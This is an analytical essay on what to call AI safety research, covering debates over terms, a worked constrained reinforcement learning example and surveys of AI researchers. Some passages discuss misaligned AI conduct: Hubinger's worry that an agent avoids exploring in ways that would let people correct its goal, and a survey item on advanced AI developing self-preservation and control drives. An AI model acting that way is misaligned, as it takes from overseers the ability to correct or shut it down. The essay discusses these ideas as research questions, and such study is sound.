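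"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that public discussion had concentrated on superintelligent agents with badly chosen goals, and that this led to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". It listed MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute under "Futurist Community" and observed that these groups had not done much with modern machine learning. The paper expected its own line of research to help against both short-term and long-term risks. On this view, a wrongly specified objective is the same kind of mistake in a cleaning robot as in a much more powerful system, so people can study it in the robot.

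This is a different reason from Krueger's, though one person could hold both. The authors mentioned critics' complaints about a lack of precision, so they knew that sceptics would be reading, and people who want a subject to look respectable seldom say so in the paper. The text does establish that they had a technical argument for including ordinary accidents. They also strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness and economics but treated these as separate problems, so their "AI safety" was narrower than the one the Future of Life Institute had funded the year before.

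### The case for narrower names

A broad name can leave researchers unsure what the field includes. Open Philanthropy reported that some applicants in 2015 could not tell which kinds of research were eligible, though its staff attributed this partly to the novelty of the subject. But a more precise name may repel people who would have helped.

Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the 2020 agenda, accepts that risk. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, he says he made the agenda explicitly about existential risk because he does not think the danger is far off. Researchers then commonly distinguished "short-term" from "long-term" safety, and he thought "long-term" encouraged people to procrastinate. He also wants anyone to be able to support existential safety without joining effective altruism or accepting longtermism, since human survival is a popular goal.

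People can want humanity to survive and still doubt that AI threatens it, so to them the name "existential safety" assumes the point in dispute. The name also fits technical work awkwardly, because a method for checking what a model has learned may serve many purposes besides preventing extinction. Researchers could avoid this second problem by naming their methods plainly and keeping "existential safety" for the problem that motivates them. For audiences who don't know the word "existential", Critch suggests "large scale risk", which is easier to understand but much less exact.

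"AGI safety" narrows the field by the kind of system involved. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. The term excludes self-driving car crashes without mentioning extinction, and researchers can use it to discuss powerful systems without committing to a probability of disaster. A reader who replied to Critch liked the term but pointed out that it doesn't immediately convey what is at stake. A more serious problem is that what counts as AGI changes. In 2023, the prominent AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig published a magazine article titled *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. If they are right, "AGI safety" covers a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, and is hardly narrower than "AI safety".

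Some people prefer the term "AI accidents", as defined in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They argue that the word rules out the malevolent robots of science fiction, because nobody intends an accident. It also puts familiar failures and imagined catastrophes on the same scale. Sceptics and believers can then agree that accidents are worth preventing and disagree only about how large they could get, whereas under "AI risk" they seem to disagree about whether there is a problem at all.

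However, "accident" suggests a one-off departure from normal operation, while many researchers worry about a system that works exactly as built and does harm by pursuing its objective. Amodei and colleagues' definition includes that case, but someone who hears only the word would not know that. The word also leaves out deliberate misuse. A sceptic who agrees to prevent "accidents" may be thinking of warehouse robots, and could stop agreeing as soon as someone proposes a budget.

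Krueger has a separate complaint about "alignment". In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026), he writes that people invented the term for the problem of building an AI whose goals match yours so well that you could safely leave decisions to it. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, was trained by OpenAI to predict the next word of internet text. It could translate "apple" into French when given a list of fruit with translations and the last one left blank, but it did not reliably follow a plain instruction. Alignment techniques turned such models into usable products, and many researchers began to use "alignment" to mean getting a language model to do what they wanted.

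Krueger thinks this shift makes AI seem safer than it is. A company that calls its model aligned may mean only that the model appears well behaved. Finding out whether it can be trusted is a separate and possibly harder problem. The model may also be aligned with an instruction, such as "translate this page", without being aligned with anyone's values. Even a perfectly aligned AI would still serve somebody, perhaps a company that cares about profit or a group planning a coup. Krueger says the word leads to false assurance, but he gives no example of anyone it misled.

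The best defence of the term "alignment" is that it includes an aim that "safety" leaves out. Someone who cares only about safety might be content with a machine that does nothing, while alignment researchers want one that is useful and pursues the right goals. Adding an adjective, as in "intent alignment" or "value alignment", makes the term less ambiguous. But these distinctions mainly help specialists. On LessWrong, a lecturer who covers the subject with undergraduates at Smith College preferred "AI safety" because outsiders find it far clearer.

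### Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument for a broad definition

These disputes mostly concern which name suits an existing group of researchers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini instead ask which research the name "AI safety" should cover. They answer that it should cover any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. They defend this definition because researchers who accept it when asked often act on a narrower one. Philosophers call the definition people give their manifest concept and the one that guides their behaviour their operative concept.

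Harding and Kirk-Giannini identify two tendencies that conflict with the broad definition. One, which they call the Catastrophic Conception, is to treat AI safety as wholly or mainly about disasters that future systems might cause. Wikipedia's article on the subject, for example, opened with a broad definition and then added that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks. Some researchers use "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the Catastrophic Conception is as old as the phrase "AI safety", which is consistent with how CSER used the phrase in January 2015.

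The Engineering Conception limits which methods count as AI safety, instead of which harms. It makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering, whose practitioners list the ways a system could fail, estimate how likely each is and recommend ways to reduce the danger. This would exclude philosophical arguments about whether intelligent agents tend to seek power, and proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them.

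The two philosophers choose between these definitions by asking what purposes a concept of AI safety should serve. One is to explain why the research that everyone already counts as AI safety belongs together, and the broad definition does this well. Most technical work in the field consists of experiments on current models and has no special connection to catastrophe. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because the text they learned from contained both, and it would be odd to assign two problems with the same cause to different fields.

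The concept should also help to reduce harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each using one of the definitions to set priorities and choose experts to advise governments. The community using the catastrophic definition automatically puts work on present harms last, and the one using the engineering definition does the same with work that isn't engineering. Only the community using the broad definition judges every project by how much harm it is likely to prevent, so Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect that community to prevent the most harm.

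They also argue that under the Catastrophic Conception, whether research counts as AI safety can depend on how it is presented. If two teams run similar experiments on a current model, and only one presents its results as a contribution to controlling future systems, only that team is doing AI safety. In practice, they argue, the researchers who bother to make this connection will be those who already believe in catastrophic risk, so the requirement works as a form of gatekeeping.

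One objection is that a broad field might neglect catastrophes. They reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect it doesn't. They conclude that conferences and journals should publish both kinds of research together, that companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders should consider proposals that don't mention catastrophic or existential risk.

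The argument about explanation is stronger than the one about harm. The broad community does better largely because Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that it ranks projects by the harm they prevent. A definition settles only who belongs to a field. People who adopted their broad definition could still distribute money according to fashion, and a narrow definition would not prevent anyone from funding work on bias from another budget. Their definition also makes membership depend on aims. If two teams develop the same algorithm, one to prevent leaks and the other because the mathematics is interesting, only the first is doing AI safety. Researchers would therefore still have a reason to describe their aims in whichever way suits the funder.

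### Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reach a similar conclusion by counting papers. They worry about public misunderstanding and resistance, and also argue that the emphasis on existential risk may exclude researchers who are committed to safety but come to it from other directions. On 1 November 2023 they searched two databases of academic publications for work on AI or machine learning that also contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They had 2,666 papers after removing duplicates, and added 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones. They kept the 383 papers that gave a clear need for safe AI as part of their motivation and offered lessons beyond one narrow application.

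The largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as mislabelled examples that make a classifier unreliable. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included the few that discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the older engineering tradition that made aircraft and medicines safer. They also question dividing the field into short-term and long-term problems, because topics such as resistance to malicious inputs matter for both.

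Their method favours this result. A search for "robust" will find papers on noisy data, including many whose authors might never have called their work AI safety. The review also leaves out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and most papers that had not been peer-reviewed, where much of the writing on existential risk appears. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these gaps. The count still shows that a large peer-reviewed literature on making AI safe has little to do with extinction, which refutes the view that the whole field is about extinction.

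The 383 papers are not evidence that the existential framing drove anyone away, because they all come from people who did the work anyway. Showing that would have required finding researchers who avoided or left the field. The authors' suggestion that a broader framing could bring in more funding is also a prediction. They don't want researchers to stop studying existential risk, and they think newcomers with other backgrounds might bring fresh perspectives to it.

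### Motives and effects

Critch and Krueger, who wrote an agenda together, give different reasons for the term "existential safety". Critch emphasises urgency, while Krueger emphasises dilution. They may have had different motives for liking the agenda's name, but their motives are not evidence of how the name affected readers.

Krueger bases his belief that "AI safety" partly succeeded in gaining legitimacy on what he saw. In *Diary of a Doomer*, he recalls that AI researchers went from not knowing about existential risk to open hostility, and then to a perhaps grudging respect for AI safety as a research topic. But the new name coincided with other changes. In 2015 the field also acquired a well-attended conference, a letter with famous signatories and several million dollars. In a separate account of that year, Open Philanthropy's staff thought the conference had led prominent people to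 take AI safety more seriously. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that publications had increased since 2016, which they assume was partly due to the spread of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI.

The history of "alignment" gives more reason to doubt that the name mattered most. People had been using the word for about five years when GPT-3 came out, but according to Krueger, most AI researchers still ignored or dismissed the problem. Once the technology had changed, the problem became central to their work almost overnight, under the same name.

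Krueger also says that a researcher recently assured him that he did "alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same researcher might have said the opposite five years earlier. This is only one remark, but it suggests that a name can gain or lose respectability within a few years.

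## Comparison of texts: constrained reinforcement learning and AI safety

The team with the email agent could truthfully call its project either constrained reinforcement learning or AI safety. Constrained reinforcement learning is a precise mathematical problem, so anyone can work out what a solution guarantees and compare that with what each name leads people to expect. Published papers also show how researchers who use the method connect it with safety.

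### Reward, cost and a limit

The email agent learns by trial and error, receiving a numerical reward after each action. It learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which the engineers define separately. For the email agent, they might set it to 1 whenever confidential material leaves the company and to 0 otherwise. They also choose a limit, *d*. The agent then has to maximise expected reward subject to expected cost of at most *d*:

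maximise *R*(π) subject to *C*(π) ≤ *d*

Here π is the policy, *R*(π) is its average total reward, and *C*(π) is its average total cost. Researchers usually give later rewards and costs less weight by multiplying those at step *t* by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. They call the problem a constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current situation and action. Eitan Altman set out the theory in a 1999 book, and *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) describes the framework as the de facto standard.

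The cost in the formula need not be a harm. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, explain that a cost usually represents unsafe behaviour or resource use. *SGPC* (2026), a technical paper from November, gives *d* two names, "the safety threshold or the cost limit".

A common way to solve the problem is to turn the limit into a price. The Lagrangian form combines reward and cost in one expression:

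*L*(π, λ) = *R*(π) − λ(*C*(π) − *d*), with λ ≥ 0

Once the multiplier λ is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each action earns its reward minus λ times its cost. The difficulty is finding the right λ. Many algorithms start with a guess, then alternate between improving the policy at the current λ and adjusting λ, raising it if the cost is above the limit and lowering it if the cost is below.

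### A worked example

Suppose a robot delivers supplies along a hospital corridor and chooses a speed for each trip. A fast trip earns a reward of 10 and has a 0.2 probability of a collision. A slow trip earns 6 and has a 0.02 probability. The engineers have limited the probability of a collision to 0.05 per trip.

Always driving fast exceeds the collision limit, while always driving slowly stays below it. If the robot drives fast with probability *p*, its collision probability is 0.02 + 0.18*p*, which reaches the limit of 0.05 when *p* is one sixth. Its expected reward is then 6 + 4*p*, or about 6.67. Driving fast more often would break the limit, so the best policy chooses at random, driving fast one time in six. A single constraint is enough to make random choice necessary here, although Kushwaha and colleagues connect it with problems that have several constraints.

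A fast trip earns 4 more than a slow one and adds 0.18 to the expected cost, so the multiplier is 4 ÷ 0.18, or about 22.2. With this multiplier, both speeds are worth about 5.56 after the penalty. The multiplier also shows how much a looser limit would add to the expected reward: about 0.22 if *d* rose from 0.05 to 0.06.

Instead of setting a limit, the engineers could have subtracted a fixed penalty for each collision. With a penalty of 20, a fast trip is worth 6 and a slow one 5.6, so the robot always drives fast and collides four times as often as the engineers wanted. With a penalty of 25, it always drives slowly. One of Ray and colleagues' main arguments for constraints is that a designer may know what collision rate is acceptable but cannot tell in advance which penalty will produce it.

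An algorithm that adjusts the penalty removes the need to guess it. Each round of fast driving exceeds the limit by 0.15 and raises the penalty in proportion. Each round of slow driving stays 0.03 below the limit and lowers the penalty by a fifth as much. The penalty settles into a cycle only when the robot drives slowly five times for every fast trip, which is again the best policy.

### Two abstracts for one result

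The engineers could write up this result in at least two ways. The following abstracts and the reviewers' reactions to them are fictional. They illustrate how the wording could matter and are not evidence that it does.

The first abstract is for an optimisation paper:

> We solve a decision problem with two actions and one binding constraint. The optimal policy chooses the high-reward action with probability 1/6. Its expected reward is 6.67 and its expected cost is 0.05. The constraint's multiplier is 22.2.

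The second is for an AI safety paper:

> A delivery robot that learns only to be fast may injure people. We train a robot under an explicit limit on collisions. It collides on 5% of trips, compared with 20% without the limit, and keeps two thirds of the reward.

The optimisation abstract offers an optimum and a figure for how much reward the constraint sacrifices, and a reader can check both by hand. It would suit reviewers in reinforcement learning theory, control engineering or operations research. They would probably object that the result follows directly from Altman's theory, and ask for a harder problem or a faster algorithm. They might never ask whether a collision on one trip in twenty is tolerable in a hospital, because in their field they take the limit as given.

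A hospital manager, or a grant officer with no training in optimisation, could understand the safety abstract's promise that fewer people will get hurt. The abstract would also reach reviewers who care about robots working near patients, and they would have different objections. They might ask who chose 5%, and why the model counts bumping a linen trolley the same as knocking over a patient. They might also ask how many collisions the robot had while it was learning, or whether the probabilities would still hold during visiting hours. A reviewer who associates AI safety with superintelligence could correctly object that the robot has very little to do with it.

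The safety abstract's claim also depends on what the robot is compared with. The robot has 75% fewer collisions than one that always drives fast, but 2.5 times as many as one that always drives slowly. An engineer who wants to stress safety has an obvious reason to mention only the first figure. The optimisation abstract avoids this problem by making no comparison, but its readers learn nothing about collisions.

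### What surveys mean by "safe"

Real papers rarely choose cleanly between the language of constraints and the language of safety, because many researchers who work on constraints call their field safe reinforcement learning. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) define the field as maximising expected reward in problems where it is important "to ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints" during learning, deployment or both. Later surveys built on this definition. They finished revising the survey in November 2014, two months before the open letter on robust and beneficial AI, so the events of 2015 can't have prompted the name.

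The definition is broad enough to include work in which nobody is in danger. García and Fernández write that safety "does not necessarily refer to physical issues", and they often use it to mean protection against an unusually low reward. In one of their examples, one policy earns slightly more on average than another, about 311 against 310, but its worst result is 44, while the other never earns less than 310. (Both also earn the same small later reward.) Someone who wants to avoid the worst case would pick the steadier policy, which is as sensible in finance as in robotics. The survey lists four ways to change what the agent maximises, only one of which is to limit cost, and another group of methods that change how it explores.

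The people mentioned in that survey's introduction are mostly teachers who show the agent what to do. The danger is often to the agent itself, such as an expensive robot or a model helicopter. Later authors put more emphasis on people. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang, Du and colleagues, 2022) says that robots must not hurt humans and that recommender systems should not spread false or racially discriminatory information, but its list of applications also includes video compression. The chapter on safe reinforcement learning in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) emphasizes drones and computer networks, and covers cost budgets alongside safety requirements.

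Gu and colleagues collect five definitions of "safe", including two from general reference works. Under one, an agent is safe if it never enters a situation that people have labelled unsafe. Under another, it has to act, reason and generalise as humans desire, which comes close to alignment. A third requires it to be able to return to any situation it has visited, so that it can undo its mistakes. Ray and colleagues object that this condition also rules out good actions that are irreversible, such as a robot giving a patient a pill to swallow.

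Even researchers who agree on using constraints mean different things by them. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven versions. The most popular limits the average total of an unwanted quantity, such as collisions in the corridor example. Another limits the probability of entering an unsafe situation at any point. The two can differ considerably if several collisions are possible on one trip. An average of 0.05 collisions per trip could mean one collision on each of five trips in a hundred, or five collisions on one trip in a hundred. Limiting the average number of collisions also limits the chance of having any, because the chance of at least one can't be greater than the average number, but limiting the chance doesn't put the same limit on the average.

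Stricter versions require the agent to stay within the limit on every run, with probability one. Even a slow trip through the hospital sometimes ends in a collision, so under that rule neither speed would be acceptable and the robot would have to stay parked. Wachi and colleagues observe that stricter constraints usually make the agent safer but reduce its reward. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) adds that an agent may satisfy every constraint now while following a policy that will violate one later, a distinction that average cost ignores. For example, a robot may not have hit the wall yet but already be going too fast to stop.

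Safety guarantees also differ in when they apply. Kushwaha and colleagues define the goal as satisfying safety constraints during both training and deployment. The formula, however, limits only the cost of the final policy, so the agent may exceed the limit while it searches for that policy. Wachi and colleagues separate algorithms with a theoretical guarantee during training from those with one only after training. They list neither kind of guarantee for some of the best-known algorithms, including Constrained Policy Optimization. Someone who reads "safe reinforcement learning" as a promise that a robot will never hurt anyone would therefore be wrong about most of the versions in these surveys.

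### Citations and research clusters

Technical authors often cite AI safety to motivate their work but take their mathematics from elsewhere. Wachi and colleagues cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" once, to support the statement that safety is essential in applying reinforcement learning to real problems, but take their formal model from Altman. Kushwaha and colleagues cite the same paper on the need to avoid catastrophic failures. They call alignment "complementary" to their subject, since engineers could combine a well-chosen reward with a limit on cost. Gu and colleagues describe the safety of reinforcement learning as one of the critical unsolved problems in AI safety.

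These citations show that the authors know of AI safety and think it worth mentioning as a reason for their work, but not that they see themselves as members of that field or that the mention helped them publish. *AI Agent Safety is a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2026), a workshop paper, suggests that the two groups still know too little of each other's work. It argues that many failures of deployed AI agents are instances of problems that reinforcement learning researchers have studied for decades, and calls for the two groups to collaborate.

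A large map of research papers may not show whether constrained reinforcement learning belongs to AI safety. The map, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, groups papers into clusters by how they cite one another. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, searched it for clusters where at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5% of papers contained keywords such as "adversarial example" or "human feedback". They found 42, then read titles and abstracts to remove the irrelevant ones.

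Eight clusters remained, containing 15,197 papers. Three were about robustness (making systems withstand attacks and unfamiliar conditions), two about interpretability (understanding how models work inside), and three about reward learning (having a system infer what people want instead of giving it a fixed reward). None of the eight descriptions mentions safe or constrained reinforcement learning.

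That absence doesn't show that work on constrained reinforcement learning was missing from AI safety. Toner and Acharya looked for only three areas and said the list was incomplete. Their keywords included "safe exploration" but neither "safe reinforcement learning" nor "constrained reinforcement learning". They also warned that some reward learning papers could sit in a general cluster on deep reinforcement learning, which they would not have counted, and the same could easily be true of papers on constraints. The search does illustrate how a name can affect whether work gets counted.

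They also came across, by chance, a cluster of 1,268 papers on the future and risks of AI. Its most cited work was Ray Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity Is Near*. "Concrete Problems" came second, although it was meant to move the discussion away from speculation about superintelligence. Many of the papers that cited it were evidently closer to that discussion than to machine learning engineering. The clusters date from before August 2021, so the pattern may have changed since.

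### The dispute over "safe exploration"

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions with unknown results, and some of them will do damage. Machine learning researchers call the problem of limiting that damage safe exploration. Ray and colleagues at OpenAI proposed making constrained reinforcement learning the main formal approach to it. They released Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated environments that measure unsafe behaviour separately from the reward for completing a task. They also recommended averaging the measure of unsafe behaviour over the whole of training, so that the results would reflect damage done early on even if the final policy was safe.

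OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) announced the same work to the public. Its example was a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them, which the researchers hoped to achieve one day. In a later online discussion, Alex Ray, the first author of the technical paper, repeated a joke that current methods learn not to run into a wall "by running into a wall millions of times".

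That discussion followed *Exploring safe exploration*, a forum post by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had pointed out that people in machine learning use "safe exploration" to mean preventing an agent from making accidental mistakes. Hubinger thought this definition made little sense. If an accident is something the agent didn't intend, then avoiding accidents just means being good at achieving its own goals. A more capable agent would have fewer such accidents, whether or not its goals were good.

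Hubinger proposed another definition of safe exploration, based on two kinds of exploration. An agent may gather information because it helps with the current attempt at a task, as when a robot slows down to look around a corner. Training may also push the agent to try things that harm the current attempt but teach it something for later ones. Hubinger took safe exploration to mean improving this second kind. He also wanted it to include a problem that Safety Gym does not address. An agent with its own goal will explore in ways that serve that goal, and has no reason to explore in ways that would help people discover that the goal is wrong and correct it.

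Shah agreed that the usual definition doesn't suit very powerful systems, but he defended it for current ones, where an engineer outside the system decides what counts as an accident, such as any collision during a self-driving car's training. Above all, he thought alignment researchers shouldn't give their own meaning to a phrase that machine learning researchers already used. Ray wasn't strongly attached to any definition. He expected the boundary between separate attempts to fade as agents learned more continuously, and doubted that engineers could draw a sharp line between accidents and everything else. For example, a robot arm that hits a table has had an accident, but engineers also want to avoid movements that slowly wear the arm out.

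Shah has the better argument about the phrase "safe exploration." Hubinger had identified a real problem, but a machine learning engineer who heard him call it that would probably think of crashes in training, and might conclude that Safety Gym had already made progress on Hubinger's problem. A new name would have prevented that misunderstanding.

Experts also classified the same method differently. Ray and colleagues presented constraints as the main approach to safe exploration. Hubinger replied that a constraint is usually part of the goal engineers give the agent, so constrained optimisation has more to do with specifying the right goal than with exploring safely. Toner and Acharya used "safe exploration" as a keyword for robustness.

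### The case for each name

A specialist who reads "constrained reinforcement learning" knows almost exactly what to expect, namely a reward, a cost and a limit. Researchers can use the term without taking a view on extinction or claiming that the cost captures everything that matters. But the term doesn't indicate the purpose of the work. It covers both a robot that must not hit patients and a program that must not use too much bandwidth, so someone choosing projects to reduce harm could easily overlook the robot project.

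From the term "AI safety", that person can see why the project exists, but they may expect more than a cost limit delivers. Ray and colleagues discuss the most serious version of this objection, which is that constraints only move the alignment problem from the reward function to the cost function. Engineers have to write the cost function too, and they can get it wrong in the same way. If it counts only collisions, the hospital robot may block a fire door without breaking any constraint.

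They reply that engineers can learn costs from human judgements, as they already do with rewards. They also expect a separate list of prohibitions to be easier to reuse. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, whereas a rule against hitting people applies to any task. This is a good reason to keep costs separate from rewards, but they offer it as a conjecture, and a rule that transfers well can still fail to cover cases like the fire door.

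A short description would be better for most readers than either name. "Training a hospital robot to keep its average collision rate below 5%" gives the purpose and the limit, and makes clear that some collisions remain. Specialists could add the technical name so that others can find the work.

None of these papers, surveys and forum comments tests whether reviewers or funders respond differently to the two names.

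## Surveys and interviews: how AI researchers respond to "AI safety"

Few AI researchers mention safety, alignment or extinction when asked to say in their own words what most worries them about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey that University College London ran in the summer of 2024. The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers in an online archive, and 3,718 of them answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

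Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control accounted for 4.0%, existential risk for 3.4%, and unspecified fears that AI is unsafe for 1.6%. O'Donovan and colleagues see these results as a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks that they attribute to "AI safety".

The question asked for only one worry, however, so a researcher who worries most about fake videos and almost as much about extinction would appear only under misinformation. The result also depends on what "AI safety" means. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, crime, misinformation and biased systems are all AI safety problems, so a large share of these researchers named one. Because the question didn't use the term "AI safety", the answers don't measure how researchers react to it.

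Other recent surveys have avoided the plain name "AI safety". *Studying People to Study AI* (August 2026) surveyed 93 people and interviewed 17 in a field it calls "AI Safety & Ethics". It was open to anyone who considered their own work relevant, partly to include people who feel shut out by narrower definitions of AI safety. *Expert Survey* (2025) used the name "AI reliability and security" and asked specialists to rate 105 research areas for importance and tractability. Neither survey tested a second name on a comparable group, so the results can't show whether the name affected who took part or how they answered.

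### Who answers

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for their London survey. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, puts the rate at 4% in its *FAQ*, compared with 15% for its own 2023 survey. Both figures for the London survey are correct, but they count different people. Of those invited, 7,595 (7.6%) started the questionnaire and 4,260 (4.3%) were included in the analysis. For its own survey, AI Impacts counts everyone who answered at least one question, but 95% of them reached the end, so its rate is clearly higher on either basis.

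The response rate was only 15%, and those who answered may have had unusual views. Mentioning AI safety in the invitation might have attracted people who like the term and put off those who don't, so AI Impacts described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50 for taking part. Some people may still have recognised the organisers. But among respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines, the median probability they gave for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as in the whole sample, so committed believers are unlikely to have produced the figure.

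O'Donovan and colleagues raise a different objection to the AI Impacts survey, arguing that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as forecasters and excludes other ways of seeing risk. This criticism applies better to that question than to the whole survey, which also asked about 11 other scenarios. Among those, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and on this point the two surveys agree more than the dispute suggests.

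### Two questions from the same survey

In October 2023 AI Impacts emailed researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 70% of those asked wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. But they had just read a definition of AI safety research as any AI-related research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than improving their capabilities. The examples included work on making algorithms easier for humans to interpret, research on long-term existential risks, and policy research on maximising the public benefits of AI.

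Another question in the survey described a single problem. Respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that a very capable system may pursue an objective that does not quite match human values, and so cause great harm while doing exactly what people asked. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the full answers to both questions:

| | AI safety research | Russell's alignment problem |
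|---|---|---|
| What respondents read first | A broad definition with examples | A summary of one argument |
| What they judged | How much society should prioritise it | How valuable it is to work on it today |
| What they compared it with | Its current priority | Other problems in AI |
| Number of answers | 1,329 | 1,321 |
| "Much more" or "more" | 70% | 31% |
| "About the same" or "as valuable" | 22% | 39% |
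| "Less" or "much less" | 8% | 30% |

A journalist could use this survey to report accurately either that most AI researchers want more AI safety research, or that fewer than a third think the alignment problem is more valuable to work on than other AI problems. A researcher who cares only about biased hiring software could support the broad category of AI safety research without accepting Russell's argument.

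The questions also use different comparisons, so the 39-point gap does not isolate the effect of the definition, much less that of the names "safety" and "alignment". Someone may think that society should do more about AI safety and also that working on Russell's problem is about as valuable as working on other AI problems. Most respondents did take Russell's problem seriously. In a separate question, 54% called it very important or among the most important in the field, and only 14% said it was unimportant or not a real problem.

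Grace and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the definition. They randomly assigned some respondents to the definition from earlier surveys and others to a version that added one example, research to identify and reduce bias in AI models. The average answers differed by only 0.03 standard deviations, which is easily explained by chance. With more than 1,300 answers, a moderate effect would probably have shown up, so mentioning a typical concern of AI ethics made little or no difference to how much priority researchers wanted for AI safety. But both versions used the name "AI safety research" and mentioned existential risk, so researchers put off by either would have seen it whichever version they got.

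Small changes in wording did affect answers elsewhere in the survey. Some respondents estimated the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the probability that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second probability can't logically be higher, because loss of control is only one way AI advances could lead to such an outcome. Specifying the cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. The same thing happened in the 2022 survey, so wording clearly affects AI researchers' answers even on a subject they know well.

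Definitions also complicate comparisons over time. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 machine learning researchers, 17% of those they contacted. Using a broad definition of AI safety, they found that 68% wanted it to have more priority, compared with 47% in the 2016 AI Impacts survey. They warned that the difference might come from the definitions. But AI Impacts also found more support in its later surveys than in 2016, using almost the same definition each time. So researchers probably did become more favourable to AI safety, even if the definitions explain part of the gap.

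### Dislike, unfamiliarity and disagreement

A researcher who declines an invitation to an AI safety workshop may dislike the name, not know what the field studies, or understand the field and think it is mistaken. Only dislike of the name would be a good reason to change it. A description of the field could help those who don't know what it studies. If those who think the field is mistaken are wrong, persuading them would take better arguments or evidence.

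*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on the difference between unfamiliarity and disagreement. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Respondents said how well they knew certain terms and how much they agreed with nine statements.

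Few respondents were hostile to safety work under that name. Only 17% agreed that "Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time". Industry engineers and researchers rejected this statement more firmly than AI safety researchers did, although they were the group most inclined to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. The industry group had fewer than 20 people, so the comparison is fragile, but it suggests that someone can doubt catastrophic risks and still approve of "safety work". The industry respondents may have been thinking of testing and reliability.

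A third of respondents had at most heard of the AI alignment problem, and 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the tendency of intelligent agents with very different goals to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Yet 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much the same idea. Some of them must have accepted the idea while hardly knowing its name. Testing researchers on terminology can therefore underestimate how well they know the arguments.

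Field found that people who knew AI safety terms were more worried. For example, 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with its literature than from disagreement with its premises.

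The data don't establish that learning safety terms makes researchers more worried about AI. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and the sample included safety researchers, who know the terms and tend to be worried. Some of the correlations were also weak. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

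To test whether reading changed people's minds, Field randomly gave each respondent one of four passages. Three were warnings about advanced technology, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. This counts somewhat against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments. But only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per passage, and people learn little about a subject from a few minutes with an extract.

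In the AI Impacts survey, 55% of the researchers asked said, in turn, that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Field's most worried respondents did know slightly less about practical machine learning than the others. Some evidence therefore suggests that each side is less familiar with the other's subject, but it doesn't show which side is right about the risk.

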